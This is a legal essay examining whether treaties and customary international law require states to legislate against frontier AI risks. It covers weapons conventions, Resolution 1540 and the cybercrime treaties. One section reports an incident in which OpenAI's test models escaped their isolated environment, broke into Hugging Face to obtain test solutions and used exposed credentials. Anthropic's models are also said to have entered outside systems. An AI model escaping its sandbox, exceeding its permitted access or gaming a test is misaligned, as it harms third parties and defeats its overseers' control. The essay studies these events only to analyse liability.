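# Does International Law Require States to Legislate Against Frontier AI Risks?

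## What would it mean for international law to require a state to legislate?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their relations with one another. Some of those rules specify what a state's domestic law must contain. The United Nations Convention against Torture, for example, requires each state that has joined it to make torture a crime in its own law. A state that never does so is in breach even if none of its officials has ever tortured anyone. On most subjects there is no such rule, and a state may choose whether to legislate.

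It is unsettled which of these holds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and that the right to life requires them to take regulatory action. Chesterman (2021) made a more modest claim in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. He wrote that, without a treaty, a state whose AI systems threaten other countries must show due diligence in trying to prevent the harm, and must notify those countries if the harm occurs. Regulatory action and due diligence are not quite the same as passing a statute, so a state might be able to meet either duty without legislating.

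### The risks, and an example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a common reference on the risks themselves. It brings together the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts. The states that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain mandated the report. Twenty-nine states, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, though the experts kept full discretion over the content.

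Three risks recur in the legal argument: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports that the experts class weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. Loss of control means that a system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The evidence for these risks is uneven. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The same press release is more guarded about biological weapons. It says that several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report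 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it was still substantially uncertain how much such help raises the real-world danger, since making a weapon also involves practical obstacles.

Suppose a developer in State A releases a frontier model, and a user in State B misuses it, for example to prepare a cyberattack on hospitals, harming people in State C. State A has a criminal code, and its courts can award damages for negligence, but it has no statute on frontier AI and no binding rule on how developers must test, secure or release such models. In a loss-of-control case, the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, and the user in State B may have done nothing wrong.

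State C would like to say that State A broke international law by having no such statute. For that it needs a rule.

### Where a duty could come from

To identify the rules of international law, lawyers usually start with Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The article directs the judges to apply treaties, customary international law and general principles of law. They may use earlier judgments and the writings of scholars only to help identify those rules.

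A treaty binds the states that have consented to it. Custom, which Chesterman describes as "general practice accepted as law", binds states generally. It requires both the practice and its acceptance as law. Fifty countries could therefore pass AI statutes without creating custom, if they all did so because they thought it was good policy and none believed that international law required it.

General principles are the hardest of these sources to define. The core examples are rules shared by legal systems across the world, such as the duty to act in good faith, but many so-called principles bind no one. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, the Court declined to treat the polluter-pays principle, which some states had invoked, as part of the applicable law. The principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, some sectoral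 treaties and various national laws, but nobody had shown that states accept it as governing their relations directly unless a treaty says so. The Court did accept other principles, including the precautionary principle, but only as guides for interpreting and applying existing rules. Druzin and colleagues' argument requires a larger role for the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law in its own right.

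An advisory opinion is a court's statement of the law given on request, authoritative but not binding in itself. This one answered questions from the UN General Assembly. It carries unusual weight because it was unanimous, only the fifth such advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years by the count of the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The judges confined themselves to existing obligations, on the ground that a court cannot anticipate the law before the legislator has made it, and they did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law. The opinion is about greenhouse gases, but the general rules of responsibility it restates also apply to AI. Anyone who wants to extend the environmental duties it describes to AI has to argue by analogy.

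General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states, although Security Council decisions can. Assembly resolutions may still serve as evidence of custom. The Court recalled that states indicated what they accepted as law by adopting the Declaration on Friendly Relations in 1970. It was cautious about decisions of the climate treaties' governing bodies, which may help to identify custom in so far as they reflect what states do and express their view of the law. This has to be checked for each decision. The Court also held that the standards for measuring a state's diligence may come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones. Because there are so many declarations on AI, non-binding texts may prove more important as a source of these standards than as evidence of custom.

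These sources generally don't impose duties on companies. Chesterman describes international law as mainly managing relations between states and rarely regulating matters within them without their consent. The main exception is international criminal law, which binds individuals directly. A frontier developer is otherwise subject to the domestic law of the places where it operates. An international rule about developers therefore has to bind the state, which must then bind the company through its own law. If State A's law never does so, the developer in the example has broken no international rule, even if the release was reckless.

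### Duty, liberty and the "right to refrain"

Governments that prefer not to regulate AI may say that they have a right not to. "A right" can mean several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished in a 1913 article. He treated each legal position as a relation between two parties. If State A owes State C a duty to do something, State C has a *claim* against State A that it be done. The duty and the claim are the same relation, described from each party's side. If State A owes no such duty, it has a *liberty* (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") not to do the thing, and State C has what he called a "no-right", meaning the lack of a claim.

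Applied to legislation, this yields positions that people often run together:

| Position of State A | What State A owes State C | What State C can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to legislate | To enact the law | That State A enact it |
| Liberty not to legislate | Nothing, as far as enacting the law goes | Nothing; it can ask, but has no claim |
| Duty not to legislate | To refrain from enacting the law | That State A refrain |

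A state has a liberty not to legislate exactly when it has no duty to legislate. It normally also has a liberty to legislate, so State A may do either. A duty not to legislate requires a separate rule. For instance, State A would have a duty not to pass a law demanding the source code of imported software if it had promised State C in a trade agreement never to demand it. A minister who shows that no treaty obliges the country to regulate AI has therefore shown that it may decline to regulate, but not that international law forbids it to regulate.

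Because these positions are relations, State A may owe the other parties to a treaty a duty to legislate and be at liberty not to legislate towards everyone else. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of jurists charged with codifying international law, notes that some writers hold a view close to Hohfeld's, that every international obligation of one subject corresponds to a right of another, or of the international community as a whole. Full liberty not to legislate therefore means that State A owes no one a duty to legislate. Lawyers often trace the presumption in favour of that liberty to the *Lotus* case of 1927.

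The phrase "right to refrain" has a further ambiguity, because it can mean a liberty to refrain or a claim against interference. Hohfeld illustrated the difference with the owners of a shrimp salad, who tell a man that he may eat it if he can but do not promise to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he can't eat it wrongs nobody either. The man therefore has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim against interference.

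State A's right not to regulate AI may be of this thin kind. If so, State C cannot accuse State A of breaking the law, but it can still press for change by criticizing State A or refusing to buy its models, unless a separate rule forbids that pressure. Under the thicker kind, other states, including State C, would also owe State A a duty to leave it alone. International law does restrict coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but that protection has its own conditions and does not follow merely from the absence of a duty to legislate.

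### How doing nothing can break the law

A parliament that never votes on a bill does not appear to have violated anything. The general rules for such cases are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission adopted with a commentary in 2001. Chesterman notes that lawyers now accept these articles as reflecting customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches one of its international obligations.

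Conduct here includes omissions. The Commission observed that cases based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on positive acts, and saw no difference in principle between them. It gave two examples from the International Court. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court found Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. In the 1980 case of the American diplomats held in Tehran, the Court found Iran responsible because its authorities did not take steps to protect the diplomats when they plainly should have.

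Attribution causes little difficulty when the complaint is that a state failed to legislate. The conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state, and a legislature is a state organ, so State C need not argue that the developer acted for State A. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to private emitters of greenhouse gases. Where a state has a duty to regulate them, it is responsible for its own failure to regulate, and the companies' conduct need not be attributed to it. The same reasoning applies to State A's failure to regulate its developer, provided that State A had a duty to do so.

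The Commission's articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state has breached a duty and what follows from the breach. They do not create the duties themselves. Anyone who claims that a state's inaction is wrongful must therefore identify a primary rule, from a treaty or another source, that required the state to act.

If there is such a rule, State A cannot defend itself by arguing that the release was legal under its own law. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state's conduct is internationally wrongful, even where domestic law compelled that conduct. A federal government that lacks the constitutional power to regulate software developers would still be bound, because a state cannot invoke its own constitution to escape an international obligation.

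State A also cannot always defend itself by saying that nobody has been harmed yet. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty whose parties promise to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact it is in breach at once, and the other parties need not show any damage. But under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent a given event only when the event occurs, so a state that carelessly ran a risk may not have breached such a duty if the event never happened. Whether State A is in breach on the day of the release, or only once people in State C are harmed, therefore depends on the particular obligation. To obtain compensation, State C would in any case have to prove harm and a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that harm and State A's failure. The involvement of the user in State B makes that link harder to prove.

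### Results, conduct and due diligence

How much the missing statute counts against State A depends on the kind of obligation State A has. An *obligation of result* requires a state to bring about a definite outcome, while an *obligation of conduct* requires it to make a proper effort. Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement on climate change contains both. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions, and a party without a plan has failed to meet this obligation, however hard it tried. Each party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan's objectives. The International Court of Justice read this second obligation as requiring best efforts, not guaranteed success. The court also warned against overstating the distinction, since some obligations have features of both kinds and neither kind is necessarily more onerous.

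A criminalisation clause is a treaty provision that obliges each party to make defined conduct a crime. It imposes an obligation of result, so a party's compliance can be checked against its statutes. Those statutes need not be new or mention AI. If State A's criminal code already covers everything the clause describes, State A has complied.

The usual standard for obligations of conduct is *due diligence*. In the Court's formulation, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm as far as possible. A state that does so meets the standard even if the harm occurs. How strict the standard is depends on the concrete circumstances, including the seriousness of the risk and the state's capabilities. Diligence also requires a certain vigilance in enforcing rules, so a state with a well-drafted statute and no inspectors can fall short.

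The Court's wording leaves some room for argument about whether a state can fall short of its duty merely by having no statute. It held that a state's measures under the Paris Agreement "may include" a national system with legislation, but that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm requires states to "put in place a national system, including legislation", together with administrative procedures and a means of enforcement. It took the stronger wording from a 2024 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and both courts were concerned with the environment. On that wording, diligence about a serious hazard created by private actors normally requires legislation, even though the underlying duty is one of effort.

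A duty to legislate is an international obligation that a state can meet only, or normally, by adopting binding domestic rules. If a clause requires a state to criminalise conduct and existing law does not do so, the state can comply only by adopting new rules. A state normally needs binding rules to meet a due diligence obligation, but State A could argue that its other measures are enough. It might show that it tests models before release under agreements with the developer, or that it refuses public contracts to careless firms. State C would answer that a developer can withdraw from an agreement, and that refusing public contracts puts no pressure on a firm that has none.

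## Do treaties that require states to enact criminal law reach frontier AI?

The clearest duties to legislate are in treaties about crime. Those most relevant to frontier AI cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and computer hacking. They mostly describe what people do rather than the tools they use, so State A cannot set them aside just because they do not mention AI. The difficulty for State C is showing that they require State A to pass a law it does not already have.

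### The parts of a criminalisation clause

Article V of the 1948 Genocide Convention is an early criminalisation clause. It requires parties to enact "the necessary legislation" to give effect to the convention and, in particular, to provide "effective penalties" for anyone guilty of genocide or of related conspiracy, incitement, attempt or complicity. Article 4 of the 1984 Convention against Torture is more specific. Each party must ensure that all acts of torture are offences under its criminal law, along with attempts and any act of complicity or participation, and that the penalties take into account their gravity.

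To apply such a clause, a lawyer needs to know what conduct it covers, what the offender must have intended or known, what penalties it requires, and which states' courts must be able to hear the case. Each convention defines the conduct in a separate article. For genocide, the conduct is killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or committing one of four other listed acts against them. For torture, it is inflicting severe pain or suffering with the involvement, or at least the acquiescence, of an official.

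Both definitions also contain a mental element. A killer commits genocide only if he intends to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. A torturer must inflict the pain intentionally and for a purpose such as extracting a confession, so the convention does not require parties to punish an official for torture if he causes severe pain through carelessness. The mental element is the main difficulty in applying these definitions to AI, because a developer rarely intends the harm that a stranger does with its model.

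The two conventions differ on jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention provides for trial in the state where the act took place, or before an international court. Article 5 of the Convention against Torture requires that a state's courts also be able to try its nationals for torture committed abroad, and to try any suspect on its territory whom it does not extradite.

Neither convention requires states to pass a law on AI. An officer who uses a frontier model to list people to kill, intending to destroy their ethnic group, commits genocide just as he would without the model. A state that has complied with Article V of the Genocide Convention can convict him even if its criminal code has no provision on software.

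### What happens when the law comes late

The leading case on late legislation is the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012). It concerns Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then took refuge in Senegal. The facts below are from the Court's summary of the judgment. From January 2000, people who accused Habré of torture and other crimes brought proceedings in Senegal and Belgium. Senegal had been a party to the Convention against Torture since the 1980s but had never given its courts jurisdiction over torture that a foreigner committed abroad. The Dakar Court of Appeal therefore held in July 2000 that it could not hear the case, and Senegal's highest court agreed the following year. In 2006 the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the convention, found Senegal in breach of Article 5. Senegal changed its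 criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008.

Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice in February 2009, and the Court allowed it to do so simply as another party to the Convention against Torture. Senegal had passed the required legislation by then, so the Court concluded in *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012) that the two states no longer had a dispute about it and that it lacked jurisdiction over that part of the claim. The Court still discussed the legislation because its earlier absence explained why nobody had prosecuted Habré. It held that a state must implement the duty to criminalise torture "as soon as it is bound by the Convention", because the duty is meant to prevent and deter, and a state deters torturers by having the legal tools ready before a suspect arrives. The same reasoning applies to many treaties of this kind. By not legislating until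 2007, Senegal had delayed the prosecution, and this "necessarily affected" its performance of two further duties, to investigate the suspect and to submit the case to prosecutors. The Court found Senegal in breach of both.

The International Court of Justice also held that a party must both adopt the laws the convention requires and exercise its jurisdiction, starting by establishing the facts. Senegal argued that it had adopted those laws, but it had produced no evidence of a real inquiry, even after its reforms.

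Legislating late is a further problem because criminal law does not normally apply to acts committed before it was adopted. Habré made this argument before the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional organisation. In 2010 the court found evidence that Senegal's reforms could violate his rights and ordered Senegal to respect the principle of non-retroactivity. It read Senegal's mandate from the African Union as calling for special proceedings of an international character. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

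If a treaty requires State A to make some use of AI a crime, it must therefore do so immediately rather than wait for the first disaster. The Court's remarks on timing are part of its reasoning, not a formal finding of breach, but they fit the International Law Commission's view that a state which promises to enact a law is in breach as soon as it fails to do so. The remarks do not help resolve State C's prior question of whether a clause covers the conduct.

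### How the weapons treaties word the duty

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article IV extends the ban to private individuals by requiring each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" these activities within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

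Article IV does not mention legislation, but the verb "prohibit" implies a binding rule of some kind, because advising people not to culture anthrax does not prohibit it. The parties have supported this reading at their review conferences, held about every five years. They have called on one another to adopt legislative and other measures, "including penal legislation", and to cover every prohibition in the convention, including the ban on transfers. These calls are not binding by themselves, but they may guide the interpretation of the treaty. Whether a state can meet Article IV's separate requirement to "prevent" without a statute depends on what non-statutory measures can achieve.

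The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit. Article VII requires each party to prohibit individuals and legal persons, including companies, from doing anything on its territory that the convention forbids to states. Each party must enact "penal legislation" for this purpose and extend it to its nationals when they act abroad.

Security Council Resolution 1540 binds more states than either treaty. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and used its power under the UN Charter to bind all member states, including those outside the treaties. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, developing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 3 also requires states to establish domestic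 controls against proliferation, including controls over "related materials".

| Provision | What the state must do | Whose conduct | Help given to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent | Anyone on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control | Not mentioned |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Prohibit, including through penal legislation | People and companies on its territory; its nationals abroad | Assisting anyone "in any way" |
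| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | Adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws | Any non-state actor | Assisting, financing or acting as an accomplice |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 3 | Establish controls to prevent proliferation | People who make, hold or trade in related materials | Brokering, and services connected with exports |

Many states have not passed the laws these provisions require. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Reports in the early 2020s from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers it, showed that roughly three-fifths had legislation covering all the core measures, while nearly a fifth had reported none. Almost every state has sent the Security Council's 1540 committee at least one report on its laws, but a report may simply list the laws a state lacks. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 parties and no inspectorate.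 The regular record of their legislation is their own annual declarations, which many do not submit. These gaps do not excuse any state from its obligations. A state with no law against making nerve gas breaches Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention whether or not AI has made nerve gas easier to produce.

### The user who looks for a weapon

Suppose the user in State B asks a frontier model for help with a biological weapon instead of a cyberattack. If he then cultures a dangerous pathogen for use against people, he does what Article IV and Resolution 1540 require State B to prohibit. His conduct is development or production, and the model is another means of carrying it out, like a textbook or a hired microbiologist.

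The law is less clear if the police arrest him after the conversation but before any laboratory work. Resolution 1540 expressly requires laws against attempts, but national legal systems generally distinguish an attempt from preparation, and a person who has only gathered instructions may still be preparing. None of the three instruments requires a state to criminalise asking for information, but some states do. Britain, for instance, punishes people who collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

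The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a user who seeks a chemical weapon in much the same way. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition therefore applies even to a compound that a model has just invented and that is not on any official list.

A duty to criminalise is harder to apply to a loss-of-control case, because there may be no human offender. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 concerns a "non-State actor", which the Security Council defined as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. "Entity" more naturally means an organisation, although a broad reading could include an autonomous AI system. Even on that reading, a criminal prohibition would be of little use, because no court can try an AI system. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention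 is easier to apply, because it requires State A to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory and does not specify that a person must be developing them.

### The developer whose model helps

State C is more interested in the developer, since a duty to punish the user falls mainly on State B and does not address State A's lack of a statute. Three expressions in the weapons instruments, "prevent", "assist" and "related materials", might reach the developer.

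The duty to *prohibit* in Article IV is of little help to State C, because it concerns biological agents and the weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A general-purpose model is neither. The duty to *prevent* is more promising. The drafters would not have needed a second verb if a ban on making the weapons were sufficient, and the parties declare in the preamble that they are determined to "exclude completely" the possibility of biological agents being used as weapons. The review conferences have affirmed that the convention applies to developments in the life sciences and other relevant sciences. They have also treated laboratory security as part of implementing Article IV, so the parties already accept that prevention includes controls on legitimate institutions whose work others could misuse. A frontier developer might be another such institution, particularly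 if, as some companies reported in 2025, its own tests could not rule out that its model would help a novice.

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia* (2007) gives this argument some support. The court treated the duty to prevent genocide as distinct from the duty to punish it, and applied a due diligence standard. But it said it was not setting a general rule for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent.

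There are good arguments against stretching "prevent" this far. Article IV refers to *necessary* measures and lets each party choose them through its own constitutional processes. Unlike a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens, an AI developer holds a product with millions of harmless uses. The parties' practice also points towards a narrow reading. Made-to-order DNA is much closer to a biological weapon than a chatbot is, yet few states legally require the companies that make it to screen their customers, and other parties have not treated the lack of such a law as a breach of Article IV.

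Geography is a further obstacle, because Article IV obliges State A to prevent the development of weapons on its own territory or under its jurisdiction or control. In the three-state example, the user is in State B. If he downloaded the model and runs it on his own computer, it is hard to say that any of the weapon's development takes place in State A. If he uses the model through a service on the developer's servers in State A, State C could argue that at least the design work happens there. Awkwardly, Article IV would then apply more readily to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can monitor users, than to one that publishes the model for anyone to copy.

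Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars *transfers* of agents, toxins, weapons and equipment to any recipient whatsoever, but it bars *assistance* only to states, groups of states and international organisations. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an online summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, paraphrases the article more broadly, as an undertaking not to assist "anyone" to acquire biological weapons. On the bare text, neither ban covers a company that gives technical advice to a lone terrorist. The transfer ban does not cover advice, and the assistance ban, which would, does not mention individuals. The review conferences' calls for full implementation may narrow this gap, and most criminal codes would in any case treat deliberate help as complicity.

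The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such gap. Article I, which has the broadest wording on assistance in the three instruments, forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. Article VII requires the state to impose the same prohibition on people and companies. It also doesn't matter where the user lives, because the developer gives its assistance from State A. State A must therefore have a criminal law that covers a developer that knows a particular customer is making a nerve agent and keeps answering his questions.

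State C would like to go further and argue that releasing a model that can give such help is itself assistance. The text does not explicitly require knowledge, whereas the cybercrime treaties refer throughout to intentional acts. The phrase "in any way" also suggests that the drafters cared more about the effect of the help than its form. On this reading, a developer who releases a model after tests showed that it could guide a novice in making a chemical weapon has assisted anyone who uses it to make one, and a state that permits such releases has not implemented Article VII.

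State A would reply that assisting someone to do something normally means helping them do it, not merely providing something that turns out to be useful. A chemical supplier that sells to the public does not assist a customer who uses its product to poison someone. Parties have generally legislated on this understanding. The American statute that implements the convention forbids anyone to *knowingly* assist another person to violate it. According to the law site Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States have a similar requirement, which means that the defendant must have been aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. A developer who knows only that someone might misuse its model is probably not aware of such facts. No other party appears to have accused the United States of breaching Article VII by including the word "knowingly", and it is difficult to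 see how State A could be in breach for a law with the same limit.

Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" to include technology that could be used to design, develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, are plausibly technology in this sense. But the technology must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of exporting states, controls specific information needed to produce listed pathogens and equipment, unless that information is in the public domain. A model's detailed answer about a listed item could fall under such a control, but the model as a whole would not unless a state listed it.

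In January 2025 the United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its export control list, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Such a listing supports the argument that frontier models can be related materials, but the resolution does not require it. The Council called upon states to develop control lists and did not oblige them to list any particular new technology. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, it only *encouraged* states to control access to information that people could use for weapons of mass destruction. Because the Council can oblige states to act, its choice of a weaker verb suggests that it did not intend to impose a duty.

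State C's best argument therefore rests on the word "prevent" in Article IV, combined with evidence that a particular model gives real help and that part of the weapon's development takes place in State A. State A would still have some choice of means. The Chemical Weapons Convention and paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 do require legislation, but the laws they clearly require are against weapon-makers and those who knowingly help them. A state can have all of these laws without regulating how developers test or release a model.

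### The cybercrime conventions

The user in the original example was preparing a cyberattack on hospitals. Two treaties deal with attacks of this kind. The Council of Europe opened the first, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. It is open to states outside Europe and has about eighty parties, including the United States but not China or Russia. The UN General Assembly adopted the second, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, among them China and Russia but not the United States.

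The UN convention comes into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and at the start of 2026 it had far fewer. A state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, but does not yet have to create the offences it requires. Any near-term duty on State C to legislate would therefore come mainly from the Budapest Convention.

The Budapest Convention's core offences are illegal access to a computer system, illegal interception, and interference with data or with the working of a system. The UN convention contains close equivalents. All of them apply only to acts committed intentionally and without right. A user who shuts down a hospital's computers commits several of these offences, even if a model wrote his code. A party must have laws under which its courts can convict him if he acts on its territory. If States A and B both have these offences, both have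 done what the convention requires in his case.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, on the misuse of devices, might cover the developer. It requires parties to criminalise producing, selling, distributing or otherwise making available a device, "including a computer program", for use in committing the core offences. A model is a computer program, or close enough to count as one, and releasing it makes it available. But the article applies only to a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing those offences.

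According to the convention's Explanatory Report, some drafters wanted to confine the offence to tools made exclusively for crime, but others thought this too narrow because prosecutors could hardly ever prove it. The drafters also rejected including every tool and relying on the offender's intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which the report says will usually exclude dual-use devices. A frontier model is highly dual-use, since attackers can use it to find the same flaws that engineers use it to find and repair.

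The word "adapted" gives State C a slightly stronger argument. In 2023 sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a language model, for fraud and hacking. Someone who retrains an openly available model for that market has adapted it primarily for crime, so Article 6 covers them, but the company that released the original model has not adapted it for crime. Article 6 also requires intent that somebody use the device for an offence, and it excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of computers. A party may opt out of the rule on programs if it still punishes the distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data, which makes the rule a weak basis for a duty to legislate. The parallel offence in the UN convention is also limited to tools made or adapted primarily for crime.

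The Budapest Convention's provision on aiding and abetting does not help State C either, because it requires parties to punish an accomplice only if the accomplice helps intentionally and intends the offence to be committed.

The rule on corporate liability in Article 12 covers careless supervision, but only when a natural person commits the offence. Parties must ensure that a company can be liable when a lack of supervision or control by one of its managers has made it possible for "a natural person acting under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. For example, a company may be liable if an engineer hacks a rival to obtain its designs and his managers never checked what he was doing. A poorly supervised AI agent seems similar to that engineer, but it is not a natural person. A customer who misuses the model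 is one, but he does not act under the developer's authority and usually does nothing for its benefit.

The UN convention has a more general clause that requires parties to establish the liability of companies for participating in its offences, and it omits the rule on lack of supervision. Its article on prevention requires parties to "endeavour" to reduce opportunities for cybercrime through legislative, administrative or other measures. That wording could cover rules on frontier models, but a state that tried some other reasonable policy would also comply. Neither treaty determines whether customary law imposes a stricter duty on State A to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory.

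### A break-in that nobody ordered

An incident in July 2026 was an unusual test of these offences. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's internal infrastructure. The system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the log of its actions held more than 17,000 events. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the incident to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was.

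Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that linked it to the outside. They reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggested that they were going to extreme lengths to pursue this narrow goal. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

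If a human had done this on purpose, it would have been a plain case of illegal access under Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, because the models accessed a computer system without right. The convention allows parties to add conditions, such as that the offender got past security measures or wanted to obtain data, and the intrusion would have met those as well. But the offence requires a person who intended the access, and here there was none. The models may have pursued a goal, but no legal system treats them as persons who can commit a crime. The staff who ran the test intended the models to attack practice targets, with permission. In its later technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended.

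The other offences do not apply, for related reasons. The staff did not aid an offender, since there was none. A model with its refusals reduced for a security test comes close to a program adapted for hacking, but Article 6 protects authorised testing. The rule on poor supervision applies only if a natural person has committed an offence. So on OpenAI's account, an intrusion that the company called unprecedented may involve no offence that the Budapest Convention requires states to establish.

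One way around this is that the Explanatory Report leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany and several other countries, a person can act intentionally if he foresees a result as possible and accepts it, so a prosecutor there would ask what the staff knew. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had used the same linking software in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. If the people in charge understood these events at the time and still went ahead, the argument that they accepted the risk would be stronger. The effort to isolate the test counts against that argument. The result depends on how each country defines intention, and the convention does not require a party to adopt the broad definition.

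Lawyers in the United States and Britain disagreed about how far existing law goes. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sees a plausible case under a provision of the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on recklessly causing damage. It argues that a company is reckless if it disables a model's safeguards and runs the model in an environment linked to outside networks. But the provision it quotes applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and *as a result* recklessly causes damage, so the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

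Their precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did damage without further direction from him, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. The second case concerned a software update that caused unintended damage to a car, but the manufacturer had meant to send the update. OpenAI's staff had not meant their models to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court had yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They also report that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions for hacking with AI, but it does not change the elements of the offence.

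The incidents involving Anthropic's models would be even harder to prosecute. As Cohen and colleagues recount, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

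The British law firm Mishcon de Reya was more doubtful that existing law would apply. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says that negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of causing real cyber harm may not be an offence. The firm adds that the next company in this position will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. That would help to prove negligence, but would not by itself prove intent.

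An offence of reckless release would fill the gap, but it would need careful drafting because defenders use the same tools as attackers. When staff at Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests, which were full of real attack code. They finished the work with an openly available model on their own machines. A law that deterred companies from releasing any model able to handle such material could have left the staff without a model for this work.

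Britain, the United States and State A are free to create the offence, because the Budapest Convention sets only a minimum. But a party that punishes only intentional access complies with Article 2, even if its prosecutors cannot charge anyone when a company's models break into someone else's computers.

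## Does any treaty about AI itself require legislation?

The crime treaties mostly do not cover AI developers. The main AI treaty that might fill this gap is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

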